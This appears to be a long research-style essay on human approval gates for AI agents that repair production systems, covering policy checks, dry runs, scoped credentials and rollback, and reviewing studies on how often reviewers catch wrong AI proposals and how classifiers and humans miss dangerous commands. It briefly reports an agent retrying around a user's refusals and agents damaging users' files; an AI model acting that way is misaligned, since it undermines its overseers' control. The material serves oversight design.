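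The other weakness is the search, which looks for the phrase "checkout failed: stale pricing cache" across the whole checkout service. It counts only errors whose messages already include the suspected cause, and it doesn't separate them by worker. A count of 500 would confirm that checkouts are failing with this message, but not that checkout-worker-07 is the one to repair. Counting all checkout errors for each worker would be a better second check, because it could reveal a problem with another worker or a different fault.

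### The policy check

Software should check whether the agent is allowed to take the proposed action before a person reviews it. Otherwise the reviewer may spend several minutes on a proposal that the executor won't run.

The strictest version limits the agent to a short list of actions. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) presents a system built this way for responding to security alerts. Its language model can choose only from actions such as blocking an internet address, stopping a process or disabling a user. The model supplies the address or name, and a program checks its format, inserts it into a prepared command and scans the result for dangerous characters. A small program on the affected machine then runs the command. The system also enforces a waiting period before the same rule can act on the same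 target again.

In this design, the model never writes a command itself. But the program can only check that something is a valid internet address, not whether it belongs to an attacker or to the company's biggest customer. In the cache example, the policy check could confirm that the agent may clear pricing caches and that checkout-worker-07 exists, but not that this worker's cache caused the problem.

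A short list of permitted actions also blocks some good repairs. In *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, Takayama (2026) tested the AWS agent by removing a network rule that let an application reach its database. The agent investigated and planned to add a rule, but couldn't because AWS's list of supported actions didn't include that operation. In a second test, with a missing network route, the agent asked for approval, Takayama approved, and the application recovered. An engineer would have had to make the first repair by hand, which is inconvenient during an outage but reasonable for a new system.

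### The dry run

The next step is to simulate the action. Google requires every system that agents can use to support a dry run, so that the agent, the safety software and the reviewer can see the likely effect before anything changes. Theofilos Papapanagiotou of Amazon (not the Google engineer with the same surname) sets a similar standard in *Modernizing Incident Response with LLMs, RAG and the MCP*. An agent should have read-only access by default, and any change should come with a dry-run preview, a reason, a link to the ticket and confirmation by a person.

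A preview is especially good at revealing that a fix has the wrong target. If the agent says its fix will clear one worker's cache and the preview lists forty workers, the reviewer has an obvious reason to refuse. A preview is much less useful when the agent has misidentified the cause of the failure. A dry run of Ramón's restart would have shown the right job restarting, and a dry run of the cache fix would list the same stored prices whether or not they had caused the failures.

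A preview can also leave out indirect effects. For example, clearing a cache makes the worker fetch the prices again, which may put extra load on a database that is already overloaded. The designer should find out what each tool's dry run simulates, because some may only check that the command is valid.

### The request and the decision

Elastic recommends pausing immediately before the first step that increases the impact on the system. An earlier pause would make people approve harmless searches, and a later one would ask them to endorse something that has already happened. The request should tell the reviewer:

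1. what exactly the decision is
2. which telemetry supports it
3. which target and settings the action will use
4. what the action should achieve, and how much of the system it could affect
5. what will happen if the reviewer declines or does nothing

Elastic's own sample request covers the first four but not the fifth. During an outage, a reviewer who doesn't know the alternative may feel that refusing means leaving customers with a broken checkout.

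One of Microsoft's sample requests shows the kind of evidence that might fit on a small screen. It proposes restarting a service whose memory use has reached 94%, and adds that memory has been climbing since 1:30, nobody has deployed new code recently, and a restart fixed a similar problem in January. The line about deployments is helpful because a recent deployment could have counted against the restart. The January incident suggests that a restart will work again, but also that the underlying fault may never have gone away.

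Once the reviewer approves or declines, the system has to match that answer to the right action. AWS's *ApprovalAction*, a technical reference for programmers, describes one way to do this. When the agent pauses, AWS sends out identifiers for the approval request, the tool call and the pause itself. The reviewer's answer includes the same identifiers and the value APPROVED or REJECTED, so the system can match it to the paused call even if several requests are waiting.

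The same answer can include the text of the button the reviewer clicked, such as "Approve Exact" or "Approve Broader". This field is optional, and both buttons would presumably produce the value APPROVED. A company that offers a broader approval should keep the button text and record what the extra permission covered. Otherwise, approval of one command may look the same in the log as approval of a whole family of commands.

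### Limiting what the approval permits

Even when each approval is matched to its request, an agent that holds powerful credentials could still use them for something else. A safer gate issues a credential that works only for the approved action.

The AWS agent does this with two layers of permission. The first is AWS's ready-made *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), which sets the upper limit on the changes the agent can make with an operator's approval. Takayama found that it allows almost everything except managing accounts, identities and credentials. The second is a temporary credential that AWS issues after each approval, which permits only the approved operation on the approved resources. The agent also refuses to delete resources, even if the permissions allow it and the operator clicks Approve.

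Microsoft goes further for tools that run inside its agent's isolated workspace, giving them a placeholder instead of a real credential. Each placeholder is valid for one tool call, one destination, one operation and one use. Software outside the workspace exchanges it for the real credential as the request leaves. For example, a placeholder for pushing one branch of code can't be used to change the repository's settings.

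Azure SRE Agent has another kind of approval that reviewers should treat more cautiously. Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations* explains that the agent first tries a command with its own identity. If that identity lacks permission, the button changes from "Approve action" to "Grant permissions". Clicking it runs the command again with the reviewer's credentials, and the result shows who granted the permissions. Only users with the agent's administrator role can do this, and the command still fails if they lack the necessary permissions themselves.

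The refusal may mean that somebody forgot to give the agent a permission it needs or deliberately withheld it. The reviewer should find out which before approving. The message also includes the scope of the access, but in Microsoft's example the scope is the address of Azure's general management interface, which covers far more than one restart, so the exact command and target are more informative.

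### What the record should bind together

Elastic's design joins five things in one record, so that someone can later reconstruct the decision.

| Part of the record | In the pricing cache example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The number of matching errors in 30 minutes, with a link to the agent's analysis | The reviewer can only accept the agent's confidence |
| Action | Clear the pricing cache on checkout-worker-07 only | The approval may cover more than the reviewer intended |
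| Person | Who approved or declined, when, and any notes | Nobody is accountable for the decision |
| Deadline | 30 minutes for the whole workflow | An old approval may outlive the evidence for it |
| Result | What ran, what the workflow skipped, and the errors found afterwards | Nobody knows whether the fix worked |

The approver's name should come from the login system. One of Elastic's sample messages inserts the reviewer's notes after "Approved by", so if the reviewer wrote "looks fine", those words would appear where the name should be. This is a small slip, but a team that copied the example would lose the approver's name from its chat channel.

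A record like this can show that the right person approved the right action in time, but not whether that person opened the analysis. Elastic keeps the full analysis in the case file and puts only the error count in the request, so a reviewer can approve without following the link.

### When nobody answers

In Elastic's software, a request for approval can wait indefinitely unless the designer sets a time limit for the whole workflow. Any authorised reviewer can resume the workflow, so someone clearing old requests on Monday could approve a repair for an outage that ended on Saturday.

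Elastic sets a 30-minute limit in the cache example and advises designers to choose the limit according to the incident. A request to move traffic during an outage may need an answer within minutes, while one for routine maintenance can stay valid for hours. If the request expires, the action should not run. Elastic says silence must never count as approval and recommends testing how the installed version of its software behaves at the deadline.

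The published workflow records approvals and refusals in the case file but has no step for recording expired requests. Such a step is worth adding, because several expired requests in a row may mean that the on-call engineer is overloaded. The gate should also alert a second person before a request expires. If the request expires and the problem continues, the agent can collect new evidence and make a new proposal.

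Teams with several waiting requests also need a list of them. Elastic suggests showing each request's age, owner, severity and target. Without the list, engineers may not realise that an agent found a fix half an hour ago and is still waiting for approval.

### When the system changes after approval

A correct approval can become wrong before the executor acts on it. AWS gives the example of an agent that doubles the memory of a program that keeps running out. This fix is reasonable at a quiet time but may not be while engineers are rolling out a new version of the service.

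The gate should therefore check the system again after approval and before execution. Elastic's workflow acts as soon as the reviewer approves, without checking again, although the evidence may be almost 30 minutes old by then. For the pricing cache, a second check would confirm that checkout-worker-07 is still failing and running the same version, and that no other engineer has already cleared the cache.

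If one of those answers has changed, the approval should lapse and the reviewer should get a new request with the difference marked. The approval should depend only on the few facts that would have changed the reviewer's mind if they had been different. Error counts and memory use change every few seconds, so an approval that required every measurement to stay the same would lapse before anyone could use it.

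Google's checks for an open incident and for other actions in progress suit this moment well. AWS has its agent check that each action is safe to apply before running it. Such checks help protect against outdated information, but they don't replace the reviewer's judgement of the diagnosis, because they will still pass if the agent blamed the wrong cause and nothing has changed since.

### Execution, verification and rollback

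The executor should use the limited credential to run the command that the reviewer saw, then record the outcome. Changing even one setting should require the agent to submit another proposal.

For a lasting change to code or configuration, a team can use its existing code review as the approval step. In one design from AWS, a coding agent edits the files and opens a pull request, which shows a developer the exact lines that would change. Once the developer approves and merges it, the usual deployment software carries out the change. The team also has a copy of the previous version. This process suits the configuration fix that ended Ramón's incident better than an urgent restart, which has no file to edit.

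The gate then has to check whether the repair worked. Right after the action, Elastic's workflow counts the matching errors from the previous five minutes. That count includes errors from before the repair, so a successful fix could look like a failure. A later count of zero might only mean that nobody was trying to check out. A better test would wait a few minutes, count only new errors, and confirm that some checkouts had succeeded.

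In Microsoft's memory example, the sample report gives memory use as 42% after the restart and describes the incident as resolved. But restarting a program usually frees its memory whatever caused the problem, and memory use had been climbing for more than two hours before the alert. A reading taken straight after the restart can't show whether the climb will begin again.

Google's Actuation Agent keeps polling the affected systems to check whether the action succeeded. AI Operator waits for a set period and starts a new investigation if the alert is still active. This helps when the first diagnosis was wrong, unless the agent defaults to more of the same remedy.

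If the action makes things worse, the last step is rollback. AWS's agent includes the rollback steps in its proposal, so the reviewer can consider them before approving the change. It seems sensible to approve the rollback at the same time, with a clear condition for using it, so the executor doesn't have to wait for a second approval while the damage spreads. The executor should still check the system before rolling back, since restoring an old setting could undo a colleague's more recent work.

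Some actions have no true rollback, such as restarting a program or clearing a cache, which then has to refill from its source. The approval request should make this clear, because reviewers may be tempted to approve an action without much thought if they assume it can be undone.

### When there is no time for approval

Some outages end before any approval process can finish. The faults in Tian and colleagues' tests lasted four to twelve minutes, so an approval request with a 30-minute deadline would have been useless.

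The simplest way to skip the gate is for an engineer to make the change directly with their own credentials. Microsoft and AWS already expect this for deletions. The engineer needs access to the ordinary tools and enough practice with them, so a company shouldn't let the agent become the only convenient way to repair production.

A company can also decide in advance to let one narrow action run without waiting for approval. Elastic recommends this only after the team has measured how often reviewers decline the proposal, how long approvals take, whether the action and its verification succeed, and how often the team rolls it back. Even then, the workflow should skip only the human wait and still collect evidence, check permissions, verify the result and keep the record.

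An emergency switch that lets the agent make any change is much harder to justify, because it would remove the reviewer just when production is least normal. Google's Actuation Agent sends requests back to a person in that situation. Google's emergency control, the "Red Button", instead restricts agents. It lets engineers pause every agent action in progress, block new ones, or withdraw L3 permission from all agents during a severe outage.

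If a company wants an override, it should apply to one named action and expire within minutes. The engineer who uses it should have to give a reason, even if only in a few words, and someone should review the decision once the service is stable.

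## How many wrong proposals reviewers catch

The catch rate is the share of wrong proposals that reviewers stop. In published experiments with ordinary approval requests or automated diagnoses, it ranges from about one in seven to three in five. The lowest figure comes from the largest experiment. None of these experiments tested on-call engineers.

### One dangerous command in a coding session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment. Anthropic, an AI company, makes Claude Code, an agent that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. In manual mode, it asks the user to approve commands before it runs them, while in auto mode an automated classifier checks its actions instead. Anthropic wanted to know which mode was safer.

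One experiment hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, so their own projects were never at risk. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about what they approved. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

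Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%) and did equally well in long and short sessions.

The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to show the dangerous command or how many testers saw it late. If testers who clicked through quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, differences between testers would explain some of the fall. Anthropic also doesn't report how often testers refused safe commands, so readers can't tell how many of the 143 refusals came from recognising the danger.

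Anthropic published the result while announcing that auto mode would become the default, so it had a commercial reason to welcome a low score for people. In a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour, but noted that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands.

### The commands that the classifier missed

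Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved and allowed six that a tester refused. By subtraction, the classifier also blocked 137 of the 143 commands that testers refused, and the remaining 110 commands got past both the testers and the classifier.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
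| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed (about 5%), compared with 137 of the 937 that it blocked (about 15%). If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116. Adding their review to the classifier raised the total number of commands stopped from 937 to 943.

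This suggests that a person and a program may not be two independent checks. Most likely, some commands looked less dangerous than others to both people and the classifier. Anthropic hasn't published the commands, so the 116 could be a few difficult ones that came up repeatedly. The testers also reviewed a full stream of prompts, and someone who saw only the few commands that had passed a classifier might take more care with each one.

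### What a 97% approval rate can show

In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Anthropic says a rate this high suggests that many users approve prompts without reading them, though it accepts that most of the commands are probably safe.

The approval rate doesn't show how many dangerous commands reviewers catch. Suppose 30 of every 1,000 commands are dangerous. A perfect reviewer refuses those 30, while a reviewer who refuses 30 at random stops, on average, about one of the dangerous ones. Both approve 97% of commands. Telling them apart requires knowing which commands were dangerous, as Anthropic did in its experiment.

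Users refuse about 3% of ordinary commands, and the testers refused 13.6% of clearly dangerous ones, so the danger probably made some difference. After 50 prompts, however, the testers refused only about 5%, hardly more than the everyday rate for commands of all kinds. The comparison is rough because the testers and the everyday users were different people doing different work.

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work, and users reject 39% of plans. So the people who approve nearly every command evidently will refuse some things. They may reject plans more often because a plan describes what the agent intends in terms they can judge, while a single command may mean little without its context. Plans also come up less often, and they are easy to change because the agent hasn't done the work yet.

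However, the 39% isn't a catch rate, because users may also reject a workable plan when they prefer a different design or have just thought of another requirement. Plans may also be wrong more often than commands. The figure gives some support for asking people to approve a whole repair, with its purpose stated, instead of a series of commands. But it doesn't show that they would notice if the repair were based on a wrong diagnosis, and Ramón didn't notice when he read and approved a plan.

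### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from answering too many requests, is hard to distinguish from trust that a good agent has earned. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, cautions that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent tried another approach, and the interviewee could no longer tell whether it was respecting the limit. If refusals mostly lead to more requests, people learn that approving is the quickest way to finish.

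Many users eventually stop the permission prompts altogether. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 48% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let Claude Code run any or nearly any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts off.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that the approval step contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users turn on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt contained too little information for the user to decide. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code that file contains. Because the reports cover only cases where damage occurred, they can't show how often automatic approval leads to damage.

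A company can prevent its engineers from switching off a production gate, but it can't prevent them from clicking Approve without reading.

### Programmers who missed silent defects

The testers in Anthropic's experiment faced a command whose text showed that it was dangerous. A confident wrong answer is usually harder to spot. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied a case closer to this, in which code from an AI agent looked right and passed the available checks but contained a mistake.

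Thirty-six people who knew Python each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent wrote correct code, and in two its code visibly failed an automatic check. In the other two, the code had a "silent defect", meaning it passed the check but broke one of the written requirements. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, and question the agent. They could submit code only after it passed the check, but the instructions said that the check covered only basic functions. A reviewer is in a similar position when a proposed fix has passed a policy check and a dry run.

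One task was to add up what each gym member owed. The agent's code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

The participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. For 34 of the 43 they missed (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was 4.17 in the first round of three tasks and 4.09 in the second, even though the researchers showed participants their first-round results between rounds.

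Most people did try to check the work. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got.

| Stage reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond the required automatic check | 65 |
| Tested a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes. The largest drop came between the first two stages, where people reran the supplied example or asked the agent in general terms to "check" its code. In five tasks they tested a sensible risk unrelated to the defect, and in another five they misread a result that revealed it. A reviewer deciding whether to approve a fix only has to recognise a problem, so the comparable catch rate is perhaps 32 of 71, or 45%.

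Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time went to repairing the defect after they found it, so the difference is not evidence that participants would have caught the other defects with five more minutes.

People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful than their confidence for telling resolved defects from missed ones. Thoroughness ratings averaged 4.14 out of 5 for resolved defects and 3.49 for missed ones. The ratings were useful only when the researchers compared them with the same person's usual rating, because some people give higher scores than others.

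More skilled programmers resolved more of the silent defects. Beginners resolved 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The rate varied even more from one defect to another. Nine of 12 participants resolved the one about refunds, but only one of 12 resolved a defect in a timetable program that wrongly merged back-to-back classes. An average catch rate can therefore hide errors that almost nobody notices.

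The results also suggest, but are far from establishing, that a visible failure makes people briefly more careful. When a silent defect came directly after a task with a visible failure, participants resolved 12 of 24 (50%). When one correct task came in between, they resolved one of 11 (9.1%). Only 12 people were in the first group and six in the second. The groups also had different mixes of tasks, although the difference in success rates remained after adjusting for difficulty. The published totals imply one more success than these two groups contain, which matters because the second group had only one.

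Participants resolved 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checks in the second round, but more of their checks tested the right thing. Seeing their own mistakes may have taught them where to look, though practice could also explain some of the improvement.

### Wrong diagnoses in a simulated control room

The experiments most similar to human approval of production fixes predate language-model agents. They used a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, where an operator had to identify each fault and order the right repair while doing two other small tasks.

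Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 56 engineering students to run a system and repair its faults. Fourteen worked without help, and 42 had an automated aid that diagnosed each fault. The students with the aid knew it was reliable but imperfect, and the researchers had explicitly warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

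The aid was right about 18 faults in a row and wrong about the next. Eighteen of the 42 students followed the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 without the aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly, so most of the students who followed the aid would probably have got it right without seeing its answer.

One version of the aid carried out the whole repair once the operator confirmed its diagnosis, which is how a gate at Google's L2 works. Five of the 14 students with this version followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with six of 14 and seven of 14 with the two versions that left more work to the operator. These differences are too small to favour any version. With all three, students diagnosed nearly 100% of the other faults correctly, compared with about 91% for students working alone.

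Eleven of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. They spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while the students who caught the error slowed down. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". An approval gate's record that a reviewer opened the evidence therefore can't prove that the reviewer checked the proposal against it.

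Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, found a lower catch rate in an earlier experiment with the same simulation. Seventeen of 23 students (74%) followed a wrong diagnosis from the diagnostic aid, again despite a warning to cross-check. On the nine faults before the aid's first failure, students who later caught the error had looked at 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% for those who missed it.

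During training, about half of these students had seen the aid fail to raise an alarm for two faults. They became better at noticing missed alarms, but no better at checking diagnoses. So engineers who have seen an agent overlook an incident may still trust its diagnoses.

### Why the catch rates differ

Two studies of everyday office tasks found higher catch rates. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the user had requested. The 34 people who had to approve or refuse every action refused 142 of the 238 unrequested actions, about 60%, and allowed 94% of the actions the task required.

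Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers requests from an agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. The 20 people who saw a conventional prompt refused 45% of the unsafe requests, and those who saw the best of four displays refused 76%.

| Experiment | Reviewers | How common wrong proposals were | Wrong proposals caught |
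|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One command per session | 13.6% |
| Bahner and colleagues | 23 engineering students | One diagnosis in 12 | 26% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 people who knew Python | A silent defect in one task in three | 39% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 20 volunteers | Half of the requests | 45% |
| Manzey and colleagues | 42 engineering students | One diagnosis in 19 | 57% |
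| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people from outside software | 7 of 18 actions | 60% |

Catch rates tend to be higher where wrong proposals are common. Hossain and colleagues expect people to get used to approving when violations are rare. But the students in the 2012 experiment met only one wrong diagnosis in 19 and still caught it more than half the time, perhaps because they had trained for hours and expected to have to check.

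Yan's results also suggest that sending people fewer, riskier requests may not be enough to make them careful. In another group, a model approved eight of the 18 actions and sent the other ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. These 44 people saw a much higher share of bad requests, but refused only 54% of the bad ones. The study took about 11 minutes, so fatigue had little time to build up in either group. The requests didn't include the model's reason for passing them on, so the study can't show whether including one would have helped.

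People seem to have judged the actions by whether they looked harmful. Of the 34 who reviewed each action individually, 30 let the assistant make an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. A restart looks more like the phone call than the announcement, so reviewers may approve one even when it is the wrong fix.

### On-call engineers

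No published experiment appears to have measured how many deliberately wrong diagnoses on-call software engineers catch when an AI agent supplies them. Existing field studies had other aims. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (2026) followed a team of eight on-call engineers who worked with an agent on real incidents for eight weeks, but it examined how they reviewed changes to their written procedures. Senja and colleagues interviewed six engineers, but none had a plainly wrong diagnosis to catch.

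Some encouraging evidence comes from people working on their own systems. In *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026), practitioners at Westermo, which makes industrial networking equipment, used AI-written reports on software tests that had failed overnight. This work leaves more time to think than an outage does. The practitioners sometimes rejected the proposed cause but still found the log evidence useful. They also found the confidence values hard to interpret, and according to the study, plausible wrong conclusions could misdirect an investigation.

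Reviewers probably also catch more wrong proposals when they have something at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared studies that looked for automation bias. Many of those that found it used paid online workers with no stake in the answer. Studies that gave experts tasks from their real jobs found much weaker evidence, or none. Anthropic's testers were closer to the online workers, since they had no system of their own to protect. But these studies differed in other ways too, and Parasuraman and Manzey's review found automation bias in experts as well as novices.

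Time pressure makes review harder for an on-call engineer, and the best available evidence on its effect comes from medicine. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made an estimate from a tissue sample, then saw an AI system's estimate and could revise their own. In 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, they abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one. The 560 include cases where the AI was right, so the 7% isn't a miss rate comparable to the others. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The experts had also formed their own opinion before they saw the AI's, whereas an engineer who has just been paged usually hasn't.

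On-call engineers should have an advantage over Anthropic's testers, at least within one incident, because they get fewer approval requests. A long investigation at Kiro might need half a dozen approvals, while the testers did worst after 50 prompts. Over months of shifts, though, the engineers could still see a long run of good proposals.

The evidence suggests that on-call engineers would refuse an obviously destructive command more often than Anthropic's testers did. It gives much less reason to expect them to refuse a sensible-looking restart that addresses the wrong cause. The nearest measurements are the 26% and 57% from the control-room experiments, where students had practised finding the same faults by hand just before they saw the wrong answer. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, but its experiment didn't test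 whether engineers who know the system would catch more.

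## What to show the reviewer

People often miss a plausible wrong answer even when the evidence against it is one click away. A better-written proposal might help them catch it, and an explanation from the agent is the obvious addition. An explanation can help by making a claim easier to check, but it can do harm if it only makes the claim more believable.

Suppose an agent proposes restarting a program that has stopped answering requests. The agent could link to the current error rates of the other programs in the same cell, which the reviewer could read in a few seconds and which could count against the restart. Adding that programs often hang under heavy load and that a restart usually clears the problem would make the proposal sound better informed, but would give the reviewer nothing to test.

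### Explanations that people can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. Its example is a maze. If an AI system names an exit without giving a reason, a person must either trust it or solve the maze. If it also draws the path, the person can check whether the path crosses a wall. Most explanations in this research instead describe how the AI reached its answer, for example by highlighting the words that led it to call a review positive, and a person can't tell from that whether the answer is right.

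Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation let the person verify the AI's answer. It did in five, and in all five the person and the AI together beat either one working alone. It didn't in the other 24, and in 21 of those the pair failed to beat the better of the two. In the remaining three the pair did beat both, but so did people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but the results were already public when Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification.

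A reviewer who finds a hole in the agent's reasoning hasn't shown that the fix would fail, just as a path drawn through a maze wall is wrong but might still lead to the right exit. The sensible response is to ask for a new proposal.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) used mazes to test how the effort of checking an AI's answer affects overreliance, which means accepting the answer when it is wrong. Across five experiments, 731 online participants chose among four exits with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall.

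In the first experiment, with 340 people, a highlighted path made no measurable difference on small and medium mazes, but on the largest, which had 50 rows and 50 columns, it reduced overreliance. Following a line takes much less effort than solving a maze of that size by hand. The same path written out as "left, up, right" did no better than giving no explanation, presumably because following the words was tedious. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than one cent.

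One version turned the path blue after it crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw it accepted no wrong answers. This result is of limited use for an approval gate, because software that can find the flaw could reject the answer itself, and a confident wrong diagnosis usually has no flaw that is so easy to find.

Diagnosing an outage from scratch is more like solving the study's largest maze than its smallest, so an engineer has a lot to gain from evidence that is quick to check. A page of prose about the agent's reasoning is more like the study's written directions, which are slower to check.

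### Explanations that persuade

Before these maze experiments, Bansal, Wu and colleagues had found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) that explanations could make people accept more wrong answers. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. About 100 people completed each version of each task. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was roughly as accurate as people, so that nobody could do well by always following it or always ignoring it.

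On the beer reviews, people working alone scored 82% and the AI scored 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw an explanation scored 88%. Adding explanations did not significantly improve scores on any of the three tasks.

The flat average hid two opposite effects. Explanations tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right, but on the beer reviews and the logic questions they lowered it when the AI was wrong. On the book reviews, they raised accuracy by five points even when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could see those mistakes unaided.

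Better writing didn't solve the problem. For the logic questions, the researchers wrote a short argument for every option, including the wrong ones, in the same tone as a textbook's explanations of the correct answers. A language model can also write an argument in that tone for any diagnosis, right or wrong.

Later research supports this. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of how people rely on conversational agents, cites a 2024 experiment in which ChatGPT's explanations lowered people's accuracy when its answers were wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reviews studies in which people took fluent writing, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. A link to a log may therefore reassure a reviewer who never opens it. The same paper also describes experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do.

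### Making people think first

*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, distinguishes two ways designers can reduce overreliance: helping people understand how reliable the AI is, and pushing them to consider the evidence for themselves. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested the second approach with 199 online participants. Each participant saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time.

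Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs that kept them from accepting it right away. They had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it.

| Help from the AI | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Right ingredient on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 42% |
| Immediate suggestion and explanation | 8% | 56% |
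| One of the three interrupting designs | 27% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, the interruptions more than tripled the rate at which people answered correctly, but they still did much worse than people who had never seen its suggestion. Overall accuracy hardly changed. As Vasconcelos and colleagues point out, the interruptions also made people follow correct advice less often. At an approval gate, reviewers would therefore reject correct fixes more often, and each of those rejections prolongs an outage.

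Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference among the three interruptions, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a short wait. The participants who most trusted and preferred the design they used tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, which is a reason not to choose a layout by asking engineers which one they like.

### Reviewing a long action trace

Those experiments used short questions. An agent that investigates a failure leaves a long trace of searches, commands and results, and the reviewer has to decide how much of it to read. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this problem, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system whose agent browses the web for a user. The system displays the agent's plan,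 each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could correct the agent as it worked. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, the person and the agent together failed on 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe searches, and 10 of 12 calculations about whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the log showed three items added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two.

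Participants found the trace repetitive and hard to return to after doing something else. Several had doubts but didn't follow them up. One saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

The second study compared three shorter summaries. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged whether the agent's finished answers were right. One summary was a flowchart of the agent's steps, another was a short text with links to screenshots, and the third listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made.

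| Summary | Wrong answers caught | All answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of steps | 39% | 57% | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with links | 52% | 63% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 77% | 8.7 minutes |

Each summary came with different tasks, and each figure for wrong answers is based on about two dozen judgements, so easier tasks could explain some of the gap. The participants' reasons are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the process looked reasonable. One wrote that the agent's steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". This is a serious problem for root cause analysis, because an agent can follow a reasonable process of checking metrics, reading logs and tracing dependencies and still reach the wrong cause.

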